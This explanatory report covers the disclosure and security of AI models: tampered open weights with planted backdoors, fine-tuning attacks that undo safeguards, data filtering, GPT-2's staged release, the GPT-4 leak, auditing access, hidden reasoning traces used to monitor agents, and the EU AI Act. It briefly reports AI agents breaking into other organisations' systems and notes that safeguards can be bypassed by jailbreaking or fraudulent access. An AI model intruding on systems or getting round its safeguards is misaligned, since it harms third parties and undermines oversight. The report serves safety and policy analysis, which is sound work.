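Fixing the flaw itself is also difficult. Fine-tuning a model to stop a behaviour doesn't always remove it, and sometimes only makes it harder to detect. The reliable fix is to retrain the model from scratch, which few developers would do for each new flaw.

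Nobody can recall an open model's weights, which also protects legitimate users. In 2026, US export controls temporarily stopped access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A hospital or university running an open model on its own computers wouldn't lose access in that way.

### Tampered copies and how to detect them

An attacker can download a popular model, plant a backdoor or change some of its facts, and offer the altered model under the original name. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a fake website that looks like the developer's. Users who try the altered model are unlikely to notice the difference.

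Users can detect changes to a downloaded model by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. If anyone has changed even one weight, the hashes won't match.

The user has to get the correct hash from somewhere other than the fake website, because an attacker can publish a hash that matches the altered file. A digital signature makes this easier. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't make a valid signature for an altered file. The user still needs a trustworthy copy of the public key, but can use the same copy to check every later release.

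These checks depend on people using them, and Zingg and colleagues note that many don't. Even an honestly made fine-tuned or compressed copy has a different hash from the original, so its maker would have to sign it separately. And a valid signature shows only that the file came from the developer. The developer, or someone who poisoned the developer's data, could have planted a backdoor before the file was signed.

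Attested training could provide some of the missing evidence. The developer trains the model inside protected hardware, which records hashes of the code, the data and the finished weights and signs the record. Anyone who has all three can then check that the code and data produced the weights. The public can do this only if the model is fully open. So far, researchers have used the method only for small models and fine-tuning, and users have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the developer. Another approach, verifiable training, has worked for models with about a billion parameters, but checking the training takes a lot of computation.

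### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Most attempts to make open models resist retraining have changed the model after its main training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, typically with 500 training steps each. According to the paper, protection varied with the attacker's settings.

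Later tests were less favourable. Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR model's highest harmfulness score was only 0.12 below the unprotected model's, while its accuracy on the general test was about 18 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the unprotected model. They also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack, so they might prevent accidents, but a deliberate attacker can train for longer.

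In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place. They filtered the training data to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In the final stage of training, a milder version passed them to a small classifier, which kept the ones that seemed harmless. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

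The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless themselves but related to dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent on this test, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also used a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

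The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific text related to the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

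### Where filtering stops working

The models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens, which is large compared with earlier tests but only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion tokens used in the original training. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $140, assuming $4 an hour for each. An attacker who could afford this could probably afford to keep retraining.

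O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be the greater obstacle. The test questions and related documents cost their creators more than $200,000, and real weapons information would be harder to gather. If they are right, a developer who filters its data shouldn't publish the removed documents, or a precise list of them, because that would save an attacker much of the work of collecting text. Keeping them secret could make the safeguard last longer.

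A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. They point out that a person who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search through thousands of papers and combine what it finds.

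Filtering seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. In other experiments, removing toxic text didn't reliably make models harder to turn toxic, and sometimes made them easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs precise information to answer a technical question but can be rude or compliant without it, and that some exposure to harmful text may even help it recognise what to refuse.

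The experiment covered one subject and used small models without chat training. The team stopped training them once they reached about 50 per cent on the original biology test. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Filtering would also remove knowledge that legitimate researchers find useful. Even so, UK AISI, some of whose staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, rates data filtering as one of the two most important ways to manage the risks of open weights. The other is an audit with full access to the model, including tests of retrained versions.

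### What outsiders can find in open weights

Much of what researchers know about attacks on language models comes from work on open models, and developers of closed models have also used this knowledge. For example, anyone can measure the refusal direction in an open model, which helps people remove refusals but has also led to the proposed repairs. If outsiders had been able to study only closed services, fewer people would know how easily safety training can be undone.

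An outsider's report of a flaw helps the developer build the next model, and helps users who are willing to replace the current one. Zingg and colleagues argue that attackers currently gain more from the same discovery, because they can go on using the vulnerable copy. Whether attackers gain more depends on what the flaw allows. For example, a backdoor that steals a company's passwords harms the company running the model, so the company has every reason to install a fix.

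Inspection for backdoors also has limits. Detectors often miss poisoning that has no trigger, and theoretical work shows that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights. Other theoretical work shows that a protective layer around a model can remove certain backdoors without first finding them. The layer also works for closed models, so a provider could use it without publishing anything.

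## How developers, auditors and regulators decide what to disclose

Developers cannot take back model weights once they are published, so they have to assess the risks before release. OpenAI did this publicly in 2019 and chose to release its GPT-2 language model in stages. Four years later, it published almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4. In both cases, outsiders soon reproduced or leaked some of what it had withheld.

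### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* in February 2019. It withheld the model's weights, training code and dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It gave researchers a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model.

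OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the risks. Over the next nine months, it released larger versions one at a time.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI had published the technical paper |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI had published sample outputs and part of the training data |
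| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse |

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a copy of the largest GPT-2 model before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2* reports that two master's students with no experience in language modelling built it, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI hadn't described how it filtered its training text and didn't answer the team's questions, so they had to guess. Their model still did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tested. They took much of their code and many of their settings from GROVER, a similar model from another laboratory, so they didn't have to work out much of what OpenAI had withheld.

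In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, promised to publish his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that he decided against it after talking to other researchers.

It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. The people OpenAI saw discussing misuse online seemed to lack the necessary skills, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the company couldn't easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. GPT-2 may also have been too unreliable to be much use to anyone malicious. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without substantiating them.

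The delay in releasing the largest version of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the model. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, and published it to help other researchers, although this also made the detector easier to evade.

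Solaiman and colleagues eventually concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because OpenAI had already described the model and anyone determined enough could copy it. Copying also became much cheaper. Willison (2024) linked to instructions for training the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published many test results but withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, and details of its dataset, hardware and computing power. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as the reasons. It discloses only that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data and fine-tuned it with human feedback. OpenAI planned to give more details to outsiders who could advise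 it on what to publish.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that competition was a more important reason than safety for withholding model details at the time, but he expected safety to matter more as models improved. Vincent reports these remarks and several objections in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI argued that users need to know about the training data to predict where a model will fail, just as they would want to know if a self-driving car had never trained in snow. Others suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid copyright claims. Sutskever replied that training data was a form of technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason that it withheld the number of parameters.

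Four months after the release, many of the missing figures leaked. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarises a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters and its training data at about 13 trillion tokens. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few of its many sub-networks at a time. It had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and used two at each step, which made it much cheaper to run than its total size suggests. Training reportedly cost about $63 million.

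OpenAI didn't confirm the figures. An earlier rumour described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which gives almost the same total. A 2024 presentation by Nvidia's chief executive mentioned a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) notes that many people took this model to be GPT-4. The total is therefore more credible than the details of the design.

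The leaked details of GPT-4 probably helped competitors more than attackers. A rival could learn that the mixture-of-experts design worked at this scale, although it would still need the money, data and staff to build such a model. People who wanted GPT-4 to produce harmful answers didn't need these details, since adversarial suffixes computed on much smaller open models often worked on it.

### What a recent system card contains

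Developers now usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

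The card also discloses that the safety filters let any user search source code for vulnerabilities and block some harmless requests as a precaution. Disclosing this could help an attacker a little, but security researchers can also use it to work out which version of the model they need.

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights, training data and training pipeline closed, so readers of the card learn a lot about what the model can do but much less about how it was made. They also can't easily check the hacking results for Mythos, because only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

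### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. Attackers have limited time and money, so making an attack take ten times as much of either will deter some of them. If a hosted model has a flaw, every week that attackers spend looking for it gives the developer another week to find and fix it. The researchers who recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models waited 90 days to publish for this reason.

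Withholding a design also stops rivals from saving money at the developer's expense. Gokaslan's team, for example, saved much of the design work by reusing GROVER's published settings almost unchanged. A company has less reason to spend millions of dollars finding out what works if its competitors can read the results. If the design makes a dangerous model easier to build, publishing it also helps people who don't intend to add safeguards.

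Perhaps the best argument for withholding a detail when its risk is uncertain is that the developer can publish it later but can't take it back. This argument is weaker when waiting does harm, for example if outside researchers could have used the detail to find a flaw sooner.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design, so an enemy who captured the equipment should gain nothing from it. Only the key had to stay secret, and its users had to be able to change it whenever they liked. An army can't hide a design that thousands of soldiers use, and it can replace a key far more easily than a whole system. Modern cryptographers publish their designs partly so that other experts can look for mistakes.

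Applying the principle to a generative model requires deciding what counts as the key. The weights are the obvious candidate, because even someone who knows the architecture needs them to run the model. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of GPT-6 Astra and similar models and keeps the models in isolated systems.

But model weights make a poor cryptographic key. A typical modern key has 256 bits, and a computer can generate a new one instantly. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and replacing them means another expensive training run. A stolen key can't decrypt new messages once its owner has changed it, but stolen weights are more like a stolen message, because replacing them doesn't undo the theft. They keep working after the developer trains a better model.

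Unlike a new cryptographic key, which has nothing in common with the old one, a new model may share its predecessor's weaknesses. Attacks often transfer even between models from different companies. Keeping the weights secret doesn't make a model secure, since an attacker with only a customer account can often jailbreak it or extract its training data.

Public review is also less beneficial for language models than for ciphers. A cryptographer who finds a flaw in a cipher can often propose a fix, but a language model is much harder to patch, as Zingg and colleagues point out.

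Other parts of an AI service have real keys, such as customers' passwords, the keys that encrypt checkpoints and reasoning traces, and the key a developer uses to sign its files. A developer can explain how these protections work and keep only the keys secret. Outside reviewers who saw the design might notice mistakes in how a service uses its keys, such as the one that exposed reasoning traces in 2026.

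Kerckhoffs's principle is most useful as a rule for testing. It supports NIST's advice to test a defence against people who know how it works. A developer can do this by showing the design to the testers without publishing it.

### What auditors need

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can't do their work with query access alone, because a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all. If an auditor tries 3,000 typical requests and finds no failures, the failure rate could statistically still be as high as about one in 1,000. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would then have 10,000 failures a day. The estimate also applies only to requests like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger the auditor never tried.

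Querying a model can also mislead auditors. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. Ordinary prompts also failed to reveal most of the training text that researchers knew ChatGPT had memorised.

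An auditor with access to a model's internals can gather evidence that queries can't provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model changes its answers to please liberal or conservative users. An auditor limited to queries can only try many conversations and look for signs of this. An auditor who can see the hidden states can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is evidence that the model lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers, though it isn't conclusive because a better classifier might have succeeded.

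Auditors can fine-tune the model to see whether safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability. Information about the model's development also helps. For example, auditors who learn that an unrepresentative group wrote the training examples know which biases to look for. The developer's own test results show which areas it has neglected, and its code can save auditors weeks of work.

Casper and colleagues described attacks that use gradients as more efficient than attacks that don't, but Ehghaghi and colleagues later found the opposite for language models. Still, the two kinds tend to expose different failures, so an auditor would want to use both.

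*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats query access as the minimum for a useful audit. It values this access because auditors can test the product as people actually use it, apply the same test to any model, and pose less risk to the developer's secrets. The two papers are compatible because neither claims that query access is enough for every purpose.

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors more access without letting them take a copy of the model. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then run them on the real one through an API that never releases the weights. This API is hard to design safely because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and rules on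 conflicts of interest would add legal protection, as in financial auditing.

### What users lose when reasoning is hidden

Users need some details for everyday reasons. A company that lets an AI agent change its files may want to know why the agent deleted one. A log of the agent's commands shows what it did, but the explanation may be in the reasoning trace. O’Shei argues that customers pay for this reasoning and should be able to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If they can't, the agent may continue for longer and do more damage.

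O'Shei accepts that the reasoning traces aren't completely reliable, but OpenAI evidently finds them useful. According to its system card, OpenAI monitors the full reasoning of GPT-6 Astra and similar models inside the company, while its customers see only summaries. OpenAI has a reason to keep the traces from the public, because hiding them makes some kinds of copying harder. That reason is weaker when an investigator needs to read one trace after an accident, and a provider could offer such access under a confidentiality agreement.

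### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act takes some disclosure decisions away from developers. It covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The obligations began on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) outlines the main duties.

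| Who receives the information | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|
| The AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation |
| Companies that build on the model | Documentation they need to use it properly |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

The documentation for authorities covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method and data sources. OpenAI left most of this out of its GPT-4 report. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

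The public summary is much less detailed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked a box for "More than 10 trillion tokens" of text and another for more than a billion images. The next band down runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so training sets in it can differ in size by up to a factor of 10,000. OpenAI listed general types of text, including web content, source code and synthetic data. An author can't tell from this part of the summary whether OpenAI used a particular book, and someone who wants to poison the training data learns little about which websites to target.

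The AI Office can also ask for further information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). These powers could give the office the kind of access that Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors, if it has enough experts to use it.

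The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed particularly at providers that had not published a training summary or had not taken part in earlier voluntary talks.

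The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It adds that legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents. The EU has postponed separate rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but the duties for general-purpose models remain in force.

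### Tiered access and its weak points

The EU's rules are a form of tiered access, in which different people see different details. OpenAI also used tiered access in 2019, when it let four research organisations study the larger GPT-2 models before the public could download them. Some signed an agreement and received the model, while others could only generate text through a secure interface.

Anthropic varies what its models will do depending on who is using them. The public gets Fable, which at launch passed some sensitive requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos answers more of these requests, and Anthropic first offered it only to a small group that protects computer systems and infrastructure. By November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the latest version of Mythos,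 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They still have to use it through Anthropic's service, so they get more help from the model without getting its weights.

Tiered access can fail in several ways, most obviously through a leak, after which the tiers no longer protect the weights. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta's LLaMA model leaked in early 2023.

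The barrier between tiers may also be weaker than it looks. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so someone who gets past Fable's safeguards could get much of the help that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. An attacker could instead lie on an application for vetted access or steal an approved customer's password. The distillers who opened thousands of fraudulent accounts show that some groups will go to this trouble, although careful vetting should be harder to fool than an ordinary sign-up page.

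The developer usually decides who gets access to a model. Auditors who publish an embarrassing result may fear losing their access, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the auditors. Small research groups may never get access, since even OpenAI's four partnerships for GPT-2 took extensive negotiation.

The public also has to trust auditors who have seen more than they can reveal. Casper and colleagues warn that a superficial audit can be worse than none if it persuades people that a model is safe. They recommend that auditors always state what access they had and which methods they used, which they can do without disclosing anything confidential about the model.
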